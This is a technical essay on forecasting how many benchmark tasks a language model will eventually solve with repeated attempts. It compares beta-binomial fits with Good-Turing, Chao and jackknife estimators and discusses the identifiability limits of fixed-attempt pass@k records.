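The beta-binomial method used adaptive allocation, while the others used the same number of attempts on every task, so some of its advantage may come from better data. A simulation with 64 tasks separates the effect of the fitting method from that of allocation. With success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and four attempts per task, the mean squared error in forecast coverage at 1,000 attempts was 0.030 for the binned fit (a typical error of 17 percentage points) and 0.000017 for the beta-binomial fit (0.4 points). Adaptive allocation reduced both errors, but the binned fit remained far worse.

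In the simulation, coverage at 1,000 attempts could be forecast from four attempts per task because difficulty was spread evenly. An even spread is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the model had exactly the right shape. The simulation is good evidence that fitting a beta distribution by likelihood works better than fitting it with bins, but it is no evidence that real benchmarks have beta-shaped difficulty.

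Kazdan and colleagues prove that, as attempts accumulate, their forecast converges to the value implied by the best-fitting beta distribution, which they note may differ from the true coverage. They also warn that developers of the largest models may need forecasts at budgets several orders of magnitude larger than those tested in their paper. They suggest that power-law fits might become more useful when there are far more attempts to fit. Nobody can use these records to check forecasts that depend on success probabilities below about one in 10,000.

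### Adding impossible tasks

Like Brown and colleagues' formula, the plain beta distribution predicts that coverage will eventually reach 100%. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a benchmark in which half of the tasks had a success probability of 0.3 and the other half were impossible, so true coverage could never exceed 50%. When a limited budget was split equally among the tasks, the beta-binomial forecast at 1,000 attempts was too high because the method could not distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones. A beta distribution with the same mean and variance as this benchmark predicts 98% coverage at 1,000 attempts.

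An analyst can allow for impossible tasks by adding a zero share, z, to the model. The failure share becomes

R(k) = z + (1 − z) × (failure share of the beta distribution at k attempts).

Kazdan and colleagues also tried a model with such a lump of probability at zero. To refit by hand, the analyst divides the averages of p and p² by 1 − z to get the averages among the solvable tasks, then finds α and β as before. In the invented data, setting z to 10% raises the average success probability of the remaining tasks to 0.418 and gives α = 0.43 and β = 0.60. Setting z to 20% raises the average to 0.470 and gives α = 0.59 and β = 0.67.

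| Model | Unsolved at 10 attempts | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law for log coverage | 30.0 | 12.2 | 4.6 |
| Beta, no zero share | 30.7 | 14.2 | 6.5 |
| Beta, zero share of 10% | 31.8 | 18.2 | 13.0 |
| Beta, zero share of 20% | 33.3 | 23.5 | 20.9 |

(Expected numbers of tasks out of 100. The set-up left 30 unsolved after ten attempts.)

The three beta models differ by fewer than three tasks at ten attempts and by more than 14 at 1,000. The model without a zero share fits the data only slightly better than the others. The observed solve counts are 1.2 times as probable under it as under the model with a 10% zero share, and 2.7 times as probable as under the one with 20%. These ratios are too small to outweigh a good prior reason to expect impossible tasks, such as an audit that found faulty answer keys.

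An analyst could instead estimate the zero share by maximum likelihood. The estimate would depend heavily on the assumption that the success rates of solvable tasks follow a beta distribution down to zero. A different smooth distribution, with more tasks just above zero, could explain the same unsolved tasks even if none of them were impossible.

The forecast of 21 unsolved tasks also lies well outside the interval of 3 to 13 from the plain beta fit. That interval accounts for uncertainty in α and β but not for the possibility that some tasks are impossible. A narrow interval around a parametric forecast can therefore give false confidence.

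### Testing a forecast on withheld attempts

The best available check on a forecasting method is to hide part of the record. Suppose a team has 1,000 attempts per task on a similar benchmark. It fits each method to ten random rounds, each containing one attempt per task, and compares the forecasts with the full record's coverage at 20, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Repeating this with other random sets of ten rounds shows how much the errors vary by chance. The team should also run the test once on the first ten rounds, in case the set-up changed during the evaluation.

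An evaluation should report errors separately for each ratio of the forecast budget to the fitting budget. An average over all budgets would mix easy forecasts at twice the fitting budget with hard ones at 100 times that budget, and a method could look accurate because most of the test points were close to the fitting budget. The sign of the error is also useful, because a method that always predicts too few unsolved tasks is more misleading here than one that errs in both directions.

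The team should compare forecast and actual failure shares (the fraction of tasks left unsolved) as well as coverage. If forecast coverage is 99.9% and actual coverage is 99%, the coverage error is only 0.9 percentage points, but the forecast number of unsolved tasks is a tenth of the actual number. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* checked a beta-binomial forecast on GSM8K and found that the actual failure share was at least 85 times the forecast, under one convention for estimating very small success probabilities. When coverage is near 100%, such an error would barely increase the mean squared error in coverage, which Kazdan and colleagues used.

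*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a beta-binomial model to training questions, with ten samples per question at each of six limits on answer length. Testing such a model on new questions instead of hidden attempts, again with ten samples each, would show whether the difficulty pattern carries over to other questions, but not whether the model can forecast coverage at 1,000 attempts, because none of the new questions would have that many.

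If a team uses the withheld attempts to choose among several methods, the chosen method's error on those attempts will tend to be too low, because the choice depends partly on luck. The team needs another benchmark, or another model's record, to measure the error fairly.

A forecast's success over one tenfold increase in attempts is weak evidence that it will succeed over the next, because each increase depends on different tasks. The increase from 10 to 100 attempts depends mainly on tasks with success probabilities between about 0.01 and 0.1, and the increase from 100 to 1,000 on tasks between about 0.001 and 0.01. A task with p = 0.003 has a 74% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts, so a test that stops there gives little information about the number of such tasks. A power-law forecast for the earlier invented benchmark with six impossible tasks would likewise have passed a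 test at 1,000 attempts and failed at 100,000.

The beta models in the table illustrate this on a smaller scale. Matching the mean and variance uses only the estimated coverage at one and two attempts, so the number unsolved at ten is a forecast at five times the largest budget used. All three models pass this test with errors of about one to three tasks, but their forecasts at 1,000 attempts range from 6.5 to 21. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* argues more generally that a beta-binomial forecast still depends on the assumed distribution, however well it predicts withheld data.

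The team could learn more by making 90 further attempts at each of the 30 unsolved tasks, which would take at most 2,700 attempts. The plain beta model predicts that about 14 of the 30 would remain unsolved, compared with 17 if the zero share is 10% and 21 if it is 20%. Chance alone would move the result by two or three tasks, so the extra attempts would probably distinguish a zero share of 20% from none, but not a share of 10% from none.

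## Estimating the hidden solvable tasks with species-counting methods

The beta forecasts disagree because ten attempts per task reveal little about the distribution of solve rates near zero. Ecologists have the same problem with rare species, and have developed estimators that don't assume a particular shape for the distribution. These rely mainly on Q1 and Q2, the numbers of tasks solved once and twice. A task solved once in ten attempts could easily have had no solves, so if there are many such tasks, some of the unsolved ones are probably about as difficult. Tasks solved nearly every time give no information about the unsolved ones.

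### The next round

The oldest of these estimators comes from wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing and I. J. Good needed the frequencies of rare code elements, including elements that had not yet appeared in any intercepted message, and Good published their method in 1953. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, adapt it to repeated surveys in which each species has its own fixed chance of detection. Independent attempts at a list of tasks fit the same model. The estimated number of tasks that the next round will solve for the first time is

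Q1 / n.

This is because, if the team had skipped one of its n rounds, the tasks solved only in that round would still be unsolved. Each task with exactly one solve was solved in a single round, so a round adds Q1/n tasks on average. In the invented data set of 100 tasks with ten attempts each, this is 12/10, or 1.2 tasks, which equals the last step of the coverage curve, from nine attempts to ten.

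The eleventh round should add slightly fewer tasks than the tenth. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, derive the exact correction, an alternating series that begins

Q1/n − Q2/C(n, 2) + Q3/C(n, 3) − ...

The first two terms give 1.0, close to the 0.9 that the plain beta fit predicts. All ten terms give −8.2, which is impossible because the true value can't be negative. The series leaves out a remainder, the sum of p^(n + 1) over all tasks. This remainder is tiny in Lee and Böhme's setting, where the probabilities of all classes add up to one, but on a benchmark every task that the set-up always solves adds 1 to it. Even in their setting, Lee and Böhme found that the full series varied too much to be practical.

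*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports real counts of this kind from an AI agent that scanned the same version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times for vulnerable code. The scans flagged 243 different places, 55 of them in only one scan each, so an eleventh scan should add about 55/10 = 5.5 new ones. The agent judged possible vulnerabilities in batches, and according to the paper, each batch behaves partly like a single decision. This dependence makes the estimate less precise, though it is still right on average if the scans are interchangeable.

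### Ten more rounds

In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the story and give the answer that Good and Toulmin published in 1956. If t is the ratio of new sampling to old, the expected number of new species is

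t × Q1 − t² × Q2 + t³ × Q3 − ...

For Corbet, t was 1, and 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + ... came to 75 species.

For ten more rounds on the invented benchmark, t is also 1. Adding the terms one at a time gives running totals of 12, 4, 10, 5, 10, 5, 10, 4, 12 and finally 2, so the estimate can be as low as 2 or as high as 12 depending on where the analyst stops.

Easy tasks cause most of the error in the forecast. Good and Toulmin's formula treats the number of captures as a Poisson count, which is a good approximation only when capture is unlikely on each occasion. For t = 1, a task with success probability p adds (1 − p)^n − (1 − 2p)^n to the estimate on average, but the correct amount is (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n). These are almost equal for small p. When p is 1, the correct amount is zero, but the formula gives −1 for an even number of rounds and +1 for an odd number. The ten tasks that the set-up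 solved every time therefore lower the forecast by ten, although they cannot be new discoveries.

In 1976, Efron and Thisted introduced weights that shrink the later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues show that using these weights is equivalent to stopping the series at a random point and averaging the results. With t = 1 and a smoothing parameter k of 4, the stopping point is the number of heads in four coin tosses. Stopping after 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 terms gives estimates of 0, 12, 4, 10 or 5 new tasks, with probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Their weighted average is 7.3. The errors at neighbouring stopping points tend to have opposite signs, so they largely cancel. Any k from 2 to 10 gives an estimate between 7.0 and 7.4 in this example, compared with 6.2 from the beta fit.

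Smoothing helps much less when predicting many more rounds ahead. For 90 more rounds, t is 9, and the last term of the unsmoothed series is about minus 35 billion tasks. For any t, the weight on the i-th term is the probability that a binomial count with k trials and success probability 1/(1 + t) is at least i.

| Smoothing parameter k | Forecast of new tasks in 90 more rounds | Rough standard error |
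|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 |
| 6 | 18 | 46 |

(The standard errors treat each solve count as an independent Poisson number.)

The beta fit also predicts about 16 new tasks, but with errors this large, the agreement is only weak evidence that either forecast is accurate. A small k makes the forecast less variable by dropping most of the series, but increases the bias.

Orlitsky and colleagues prove that no estimator can do much better in the worst case. The greatest distance t for accurate prediction grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so doubling that distance requires roughly squaring the sample size. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes the unsmoothed formula as reliable up to t = 1 and potentially unstable beyond it. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) adds that estimators that do well on shuffled data may predict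 poorly when the data keep their original order, which matters to an evaluator whose provider might change the model between rounds.

A forecast for twice as many runs is still useful. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent then made another eight runs at each of the 83 tasks and solved seven of the tasks. The paper doesn't attribute these solves to the modifications, because a task with a 10% success rate stays unsolved through eight runs 43% of the time. An analyst could use the original agent's solve counts to estimate how many of the 83 tasks it would have solved in eight more runs without any changes.

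### All the hidden solvable tasks

The jackknife and Chao's estimator aim at the whole number of hidden solvable tasks, with no limit on further attempts. The simpler is the first-order jackknife, from Burnham and Overton's *Estimation of the size of a closed population* (1978). It compares the results of all n rounds with the average result when one round is left out. The invented set-up solved 70 tasks in ten rounds and 68.8 in nine, on average. The jackknife assumes that the number of hidden solvable tasks falls in proportion to 1/n. If it is a/9 after nine rounds and a/10 after ten, the difference of 1.2 implies that a is 108, so 10.8 hidden tasks remain. In general, the estimate is

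(n − 1)/n × Q1.

Higher-order versions leave out several rounds at a time and add terms for Q2, Q3 and so on. The second-order estimate is 14.7.

Anne Chao, a statistician, published the other estimator in 1984 for a related problem and in 1987 for capture-recapture surveys. Chao and Colwell explain it with the Good-Turing method. The next round should solve about Q1/n new tasks, here 1.2. The same method estimates the average success probability of the tasks solved once as roughly 2 × Q2/((n − 1) × Q1), or 14.8%. If the hidden tasks were equally easy, it would take 1.2/0.148, or 8.1, of them to produce 1.2 new solves. They are probably harder, since the set-up has never solved them, so there are probably more than 8.1. The general formula is

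(n − 1)/n × Q1² / (2 × Q2).

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality makes this argument rigorous. It states that for any two lists of numbers a and b,

(sum of a × b)² ≤ (sum of a²) × (sum of b²).

For each task with success probability p above zero, let a = (1 − p)^(n/2) and b = p × (1 − p)^(n/2 − 1). The three sums are then familiar quantities:

- The sum of a² is the sum of (1 − p)^n, the expected number of hidden solvable tasks, H.
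- The sum of a × b is the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), which is the expected value of Q1 divided by n.
- The sum of b² is the sum of p² × (1 − p)^(n − 2), which is the expected value of Q2 divided by n(n − 1)/2.

Substituting these into the inequality and solving for H gives

H ≥ (n − 1)/n × E(Q1)² / (2 × E(Q2)),

where E marks an expected value. The two sides are equal only if all solvable tasks are equally hard. In practice, Chao and Colwell explain, the estimate is nearly unbiased if the hardest tasks are about equally hard, however much the easy ones differ, because easy tasks hardly affect Q0, Q1 or Q2. Impossible tasks don't affect the argument either, since they never add to Q1 or Q2. The bound therefore holds whatever the zero share is. It applies to expected counts, however, and an estimate from one set of observed counts can be too high by chance.

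Chao and Colwell also describe an improved bound that uses Q3 and Q4. Here it gives 9.8 tasks. To forecast the number of new solves in a limited number of further rounds, they treat the hidden tasks as equally hard. With 8.1 hidden tasks and 1.2 new solves expected in the next round, the forecast is 6.1 new tasks in ten more rounds and all 8.1 in 90.

| Method | New tasks in the next round | In ten more rounds | Without limit |
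|---|---|---|---|
| Good-Turing | 1.2 | – | – |
| Good-Toulmin, all terms | – | 2 | – |
| Smoothed Good-Toulmin, k = 4 | – | 7.3 | – |
| First-order jackknife | – | – | 10.8 |
| Chao | – | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Plain beta fit | 0.9 | 6.2 | 30 |

Except for the unsmoothed series, the methods give roughly the same estimates for up to ten more rounds. With unlimited rounds, their estimates differ by a factor of three or more, and the beta fit then treats every unsolved task as solvable.

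Chao's estimator has a good record on animals. *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability* (Chao, 1987) tests it on a population of 135 wild rabbits that biologists had penned and trapped for 18 nights. The biologists caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice. Chao's estimate of the total was 134, while a standard method that assumes equal catchability gave 96. Another test used 14 samples of Edinburgh's 420 taxis, each covering five sampling occasions. Chao's estimates averaged about 400 and the jackknife's about 285, but individual Chao estimates ranged from 253 to 691.

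Most of the captured taxis had turned up only once or twice, but on the invented benchmark the set-up solved 70 tasks, 50 of them at least three times. Chao recommends the method for small capture probabilities and warns that it will fail if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

### How much they miss when difficulty has a heavy tail

The size of the failure follows from a short calculation. This derivation is original and does not come from Chao or the other papers. Suppose that the success probabilities of the solvable tasks follow a beta distribution, whose density near zero is proportional to p^(α − 1). For large n, the expected number of tasks with exactly c solves, where c is small, is proportional to

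Γ(α + c) / c!.

This comes from the substitution z = pn, which also gave the power law for the failure share. Since Γ(α + 1) = α × Γ(α), the expected numbers of solvable tasks with zero, one and two solves are in the ratio

1 : α : α(α + 1)/2.

If H solvable tasks are hidden, Q1 is therefore about αH and Q2 about α(α + 1)H/2. Putting these into Chao's formula gives

(αH)² / (α(α + 1)H) = H × α/(1 + α).

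The jackknife is close to Q1 for large n, so it gives αH.

| α | Share of hidden solvable tasks found by Chao | By the first-order jackknife |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (for example, an even spread) | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.34 (fit to the invented data) | 25% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 10% |

The jackknife is right at α = 1 because the number of hidden tasks then falls in proportion to 1/n. But it is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, and at α = 2 it gives twice the true number.

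For an exact beta distribution, Chao's share at n attempts is α/(1 + α) multiplied by (β + n − 2)/(β + n − 1). With the fitted values and ten attempts, this share is 23%, so the large-n result is already a good approximation. Both shares are calculated from ratios of expected counts, so estimates from a single evaluation will scatter around them.

Chao's simulations support the result for an even spread. In one simulation, 200 animals had capture probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. Subtracting the expected number of captured animals from the average estimates shows that the method accounted for about 87% of the missed animals after five occasions, 77% after seven and 68% after ten. The share falls towards the predicted 50% as the survey continues, because animals that are easier to catch drop out of the low counts and those that are hardest to catch make up more of the animals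 still missing.

More rounds therefore reduce the number of hidden tasks but do not remove the bias. When α is 0.34, Chao's estimator still counts only about a quarter of the tasks that remain hidden. The next round's 1.2 new solves could come from eight tasks with a 15% chance each or from 30 tasks with a 4% chance each. Under a heavy tail, many hidden tasks have such a low chance of being solved that they hardly affect Q1 or Q2.

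A power-law coverage curve with a small exponent comes from this kind of tail. The estimators therefore miss the largest share of hidden tasks when coverage rises most slowly, and fitted exponents for language models are often well below 1. If α is 0.34 and no task is impossible, the estimate of 8.1 hidden tasks is about a quarter of the true number. If 20 of the 100 tasks are impossible, as in one of the earlier beta models, only ten solvable tasks remain hidden, and the estimate accounts for most of them.

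### The cap and the false passes

The list of tasks gives the evaluator an upper limit that wildlife biologists lack. On the invented benchmark, no more than 30 hidden tasks can exist. Without such a limit, estimates can vary widely. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in 20 software projects, fits three curves to the times at which developers fixed 2,445 known bugs. The curves fit the observed period about equally well, but their estimates of how many bugs developers will eventually fix range from 13,030 to 747,859.

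If an estimate exceeds the number of unsolved tasks, the evaluator should reduce it to that number. This can easily happen when Q2 is small. If only two tasks, instead of eight, had been solved twice, Chao's formula would give 32 hidden tasks. The evaluator should then report 30 and add that the data were too sparse for a more informative estimate.

The cap also matters for the confidence interval. Chao and Colwell give a variance formula and an interval that allows for the estimate's skewed errors. On the invented data, the interval runs from 2.1 to 30.5 hidden tasks, nearly the whole range the list allows. It also measures only sampling error. If the hardest tasks vary in difficulty, the estimator is biased low, and the interval will be too low as well.

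Grader errors add to the uncertainty. A single false pass moves an impossible task from Q0 to Q1, which raises the Chao estimate in the invented example from 8.1 hidden tasks to 9.5. Suppose that three of the 12 single solves are false. Correcting them lowers Q1 to nine and the Chao estimate to 4.6, a fall of 44%, while coverage at ten attempts falls only from 70% to 67%. The jackknife estimate drops from 10.8 to 8.1 and the Good-Turing rate from 1.2 to 0.9. Chao's estimate changes most because it depends on the square of Q1.

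### When to stop

The Good-Turing rate can help a team decide whether to run another round. Another round on only the 30 unsolved tasks takes 30 attempts and should solve about 1.2 of them, or about one new task per 25 attempts. The team can stop when solving a new task takes more attempts than it is worth to them.

To keep the rate up to date, the team must keep attempting the tasks in Q1 as well as the unsolved ones. It can drop a task after its third solve and still know Q0, Q1 and Q2 exactly. In the invented example, 50 tasks have two solves or fewer, so the next round takes at most 50 attempts instead of 100.

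Many hidden tasks can remain even when the rate of new solves is low. Under the plain beta fit, the rate after 44 rounds would be about one new task every seven rounds, or roughly 130 attempts at unsolved tasks for each new solve. A team might reasonably stop at that rate, though the same fit predicts that about 12 more tasks would be solved between rounds 44 and 1,000.

Chao and Colwell describe a stricter rule: continue until no species has exactly one detection, at which point Chao's estimate of the hidden number is zero. Their method predicts that the invented set-up would need about 34 more rounds, for a total of 44. The beta fit predicts that about six tasks would still have exactly one solve by then, so the number of single solves would be a useful check on the assumption of equal difficulty.

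Even the stricter rule can stop the search far too early if the difficulty distribution has a gap. In the earlier example, 70 tasks have a success probability of 0.1 and 30 have a probability of one in a million. After 100 rounds, the set-up will almost certainly have solved each of the 70 at least twice and none of the 30. Q1 is then zero, so the search counts as complete under the rule, although 30 solvable tasks remain unsolved.

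The rate is also noisy when Q1 is small. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), a paper on how often to restart a method for grouping data, warns that a stopping rule based on this rate alone may stop too early when there have been few runs. In the invented example, with 12 single solves, the rate's standard error is about 0.35 tasks per round, so one low value is not a good reason to stop, especially early on.

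### What researchers have counted so far

No published study appears to have applied capture-recapture estimators to the unsolved tasks of a benchmark. The nearest work estimates how many different answers a model can give. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) built a system called KnowSum to estimate how many mathematical theorems a language model can name. They sent each of several models the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 theorems each time. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and merged names that led to the same page. They then counted how often each theorem appeared and used the smoothed Good-Toulmin estimator to predict how many new ones would turn up in 100 times as many further queries.

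ChatGPT-3.5 named 868 different theorems and ChatGPT-4o named 702. Adding the estimated number of unseen theorems reversed the order, with totals of 1,064 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 1,189 for ChatGPT-4o. Li and colleagues conclude that rankings based only on observed answers can be misleading.

The reversal depends on a very long extrapolation. With 600,000 requested answers and t = 100, Orlitsky and colleagues' bound on this estimator's error is about 0.83, up to a constant factor. Always guessing half the maximum possible number would give an error of at most 0.25 on the same scale, so the bound gives no real assurance that the estimate is accurate at that distance. Some of KnowSum's other results are inconsistent. It estimates that Mistral-7B can name 1,723 diseases that affect particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases of all kinds, although the first group is part of the second.

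KnowSum's target also differs from the number of hidden solvable tasks. Nobody has a list of the theorems that a model might name, so the estimate has no natural cap like the 30 unsolved tasks. A model that keeps naming Pythagoras's theorem has less room in its answers for obscure theorems. On a benchmark that gives every task the same number of attempts, easy tasks don't take attempts away from hard ones. A model may also be able to name a theorem without being able to prove it.

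Other studies also apply these methods to a model's outputs in place of animals. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Chao's formula to distinct units a model produces, and stresses that the estimates hold only for the sampling methods used. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the Good-Turing method to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers can have. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) scores generated text with capture-recapture formulas, including one from Otis and colleagues' family of models.

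Researchers could test the estimators on Brown and colleagues' public records without running a model again. They could calculate the Chao and jackknife estimates from ten random rounds, then compare them with the number of tasks that were unsolved in those rounds but solved at least once in the full record. For a benchmark whose curve has a fitted exponent of about 0.34, the calculation above predicts that Chao's estimate will be roughly a quarter of the true number of hidden solvable tasks. The full record would show somewhat fewer of these tasks than exist, because 10,000 attempts still miss the hardest ones.

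## Finding the range of answers the counts allow

Estimates of the number of hidden solvable tasks on the invented benchmark range from 8 to 30. Adding more tasks with ten attempts each would not show which estimate is right, because different difficulty distributions can produce the same solve counts but imply different numbers of hidden tasks. But an analyst can work out the full range of numbers that fit the counts.

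### The warning from wildlife surveys

Biologists met this problem first. *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Link, 2003) showed that reasonable models of unequal catchability can predict almost identical data from populations of very different sizes. Biologists already accepted that a survey can estimate only the catchable population, but Link pointed out that the problem remains even if every animal is catchable.

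*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) gives an example with six trapping occasions, in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. In one population, the probabilities of capture on each occasion are spread evenly between about 0.01 and 0.76. In the other, each animal's probability is 0.16, 0.45 or 0.69. Among the animals caught, the expected shares with one capture, two captures and so on are the same in both populations. But for every 100 animals caught, the traps miss about 22 in the first population and 15 in the second.

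Another of Link's examples uses two smooth distributions that an analyst might well choose, a beta and a logit-normal (in which the log-odds of capture follow a bell curve). After five occasions, the expected shares under the two distributions differ by only about 0.1 percentage points, but the beta implies 156 missed animals for every 100 caught and the logit-normal implies 83.

Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) replied in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* that the counts do determine the population size if the analyst knows which family the distribution belongs to. Three occasions are enough for a beta distribution, and 2m occasions for a distribution with at most m different values. Link answered, in a response printed with their paper, that analysts usually choose a family for convenience and may be unable to tell from the data which family is right.

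In his example, expressed in whole animals, biologists trap on four nights and catch 195 different animals, 84 of them once, 54 twice, 36 three times and 21 four times. These are exactly the expected numbers for two different populations. One has 384 animals, whose capture probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 3/2. The other has 256 animals, three quarters of which have a 25% chance of capture per night, while the rest have a 75% chance.

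Link also argued that a nonparametric method such as the jackknife doesn't avoid the problem. The jackknife makes an assumption about how the number of missed animals shrinks. According to Link, a beta distribution meets that assumption only if its first parameter is a whole number, and few analysts would have reason to believe it is.

### Knowing the number of tasks does not solve it

An evaluator knows how many tasks the benchmark has but not how many of them are solvable, so the difficulty remains. Suppose the 384 animals are tasks, with four attempts at each. If the second distribution is right, 256 of the tasks are solvable and the other 128 are impossible.

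| | All 384 tasks solvable | 128 tasks impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved once, twice, three times, four times | 84, 54, 36, 21 | 84, 54, 36, 21 |
| Tasks with no solves | 189 | 189 |
| Hidden solvable tasks | 189 | 61 |
| Tasks unsolved after 100 attempts each | 43 | 128 |

(Expected numbers.)

Royle (2006), in *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, made this argument for site-occupancy surveys like the earlier one of toads. In one example, a species lives at 75% of the sites and observers visit each site five times. A beta model that predicts nearly the same counts gives an occupancy of 91%, and a model with two classes of site gives 62%. With 200 sites, a statistical test would reject either wrong model about 5% of the time, no more often than it would reject the true one.

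The same thing happened in a survey of real birds. Observers visited 50 stops along a route 11 times and saw tree swallows at 58% of them. Three models fitted these records about equally well but gave occupancy estimates of 67%, 78% and 92%. For catbirds, the estimates were all between 43% and 47%, so the choice of model does not always matter this much. Royle found that it matters less when few sites have a very low chance of detection, but tasks with a very low chance of success are common on hard benchmarks.

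In *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, Farcomeni and Tardella (2012) found a small additional clue for wildlife surveys. The chance variation in the number of animals caught differs between a population of 384 and one of 256. In simulations of Link's example, a test using this difference picked the right population 41% of the time when the true size was 384 and 76% when it was 256. This is weak evidence at best, and it is unavailable on a benchmark, where both explanations involve the same 384 tasks.

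### What n attempts per task determine

The general result for benchmarks comes from *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, a September 2026 preprint by Singh and Singh. The preprint is the source of the earlier statement that pooled solve counts from n attempts per task determine only the first n moments of the difficulty distribution, which are the averages of p, p^2, and so on up to p^n.

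This is because the chance of exactly c solves in n attempts, C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c), is a polynomial in p of degree n, so its average over the tasks depends only on the averages of p, p², …, p^n. These averages are called moments, and they can be estimated from the counts. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, estimate the j-th moment by averaging C(c, j)/C(n, j) over the tasks. For one task, this ratio is the fraction of all sets of j attempts in which every attempt succeeded. In the invented data, this gives 0.376 for the first moment and 0.265 for the second.

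The failure share at k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which expands into powers of p up to p^k. At two attempts it is

R(2) = 1 − 2 × 0.376 + 0.265 = 0.513,

as in the observed curve. At eleven attempts it involves the eleventh moment, which ten attempts per task do not measure. The first ten moments restrict the eleventh but generally do not fix it. Singh and Singh prove that for every k above n, there are two distributions with identical expected counts and different failure shares at k attempts.

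Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise, but estimating another moment requires more attempts per task. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) also states the moment result and credits it to statistical work from the 1950s and 1960s. The preprint's central claim therefore rests on well-established mathematics, even though the preprint is new.

Tian and colleagues prove a related limit on how accurately any method can recover the whole distribution of success probabilities. They measure error by how far the estimated probabilities would have to move, on average, to match the true ones. With t attempts per task, the worst-case error of any method is above 1/(4t), however many tasks there are. For ten attempts the limit is 0.025. An error of that size matters for a forecast at 1,000 attempts, which depends mostly on tasks with success probabilities between 0.001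 and 0.1.

### Two benchmarks with the same counts

Two distributions of success probability can produce the same counts after a few attempts per task but different counts after more attempts. For example, success probabilities on one benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On another, half of the tasks have a success probability of 0.211 and half have 0.789. After three attempts per task, both benchmarks have a quarter of their tasks at each possible count (zero, one, two or three solves).

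| Attempts per task | Unsolved, even spread | Unsolved, two values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | about 1 task in 40 billion |

The first benchmark is the earlier example of an even spread, and its failure share follows a power law for large k. The second benchmark's failure share eventually falls exponentially, because every task has a success rate of at least 0.211 per attempt.

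Singh and Singh build the same kind of pair for 64 attempts per task. One distribution is again the even spread. The other has only 33 values, the smallest about 0.0013, chosen by a standard method of numerical integration (Gauss–Legendre quadrature) so that its first 64 moments match those of the even spread. The two distributions give exactly the same expected counts. Even at 1,000 attempts their failure shares are close, at 0.100% for the even spread and 0.092% for the other. At 10,000 attempts the shares are 0.01% and less than a millionth of a percent.

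Singh and Singh also construct pairs of smooth densities that give the same counts but behave differently near zero, so the problem isn't limited to benchmarks with exactly 33 levels of difficulty. In one pair, the failure shares follow power laws with exponents of 1 and 2. In another, the exponents are equal but one failure share eventually becomes five times the other. A fitted exponent therefore also depends on the assumed family, unless the analyst has other evidence for it.

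### Ranges from real records

To measure the range in practice, Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' public records of 10,000 attempts per task. They treated each task's solve rate in the full record as its true success probability. They then calculated the counts that an evaluation with 16 or 64 attempts per task would produce if it had unlimited tasks of the same kind. Finally, they found the lowest and highest share of tasks that could still be unsolved after 1,000 attempts under any difficulty distribution that produces those counts.

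| Benchmark and model | Failure share at 1,000 attempts, full record | Identified range from 16 attempts | Identified range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.73% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.14% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

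For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the highest value compatible with the counts from 16 attempts per task is about 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 attempts, the highest and lowest values differ by less than 4%. These figures come from four chosen cases, which Singh and Singh do not claim are typical.

The range of answers for GSM8K is almost a single point because one problem accounts for the failures. The model solved that problem in 13 of its 10,000 attempts, while its success rate on each of the other 126 was above 20%. After 64 attempts, each of those 126 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of having no solves, so nearly all the zeros and ones in the counts come from the hard problem. The ratio of ones to zeros gives that problem's success probability. The share with two solves shows that there is no spread among the hardest tasks, because a spread would make that share larger. Chao's estimator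 is based on the same inequality, whose two sides are equal when there is no spread.

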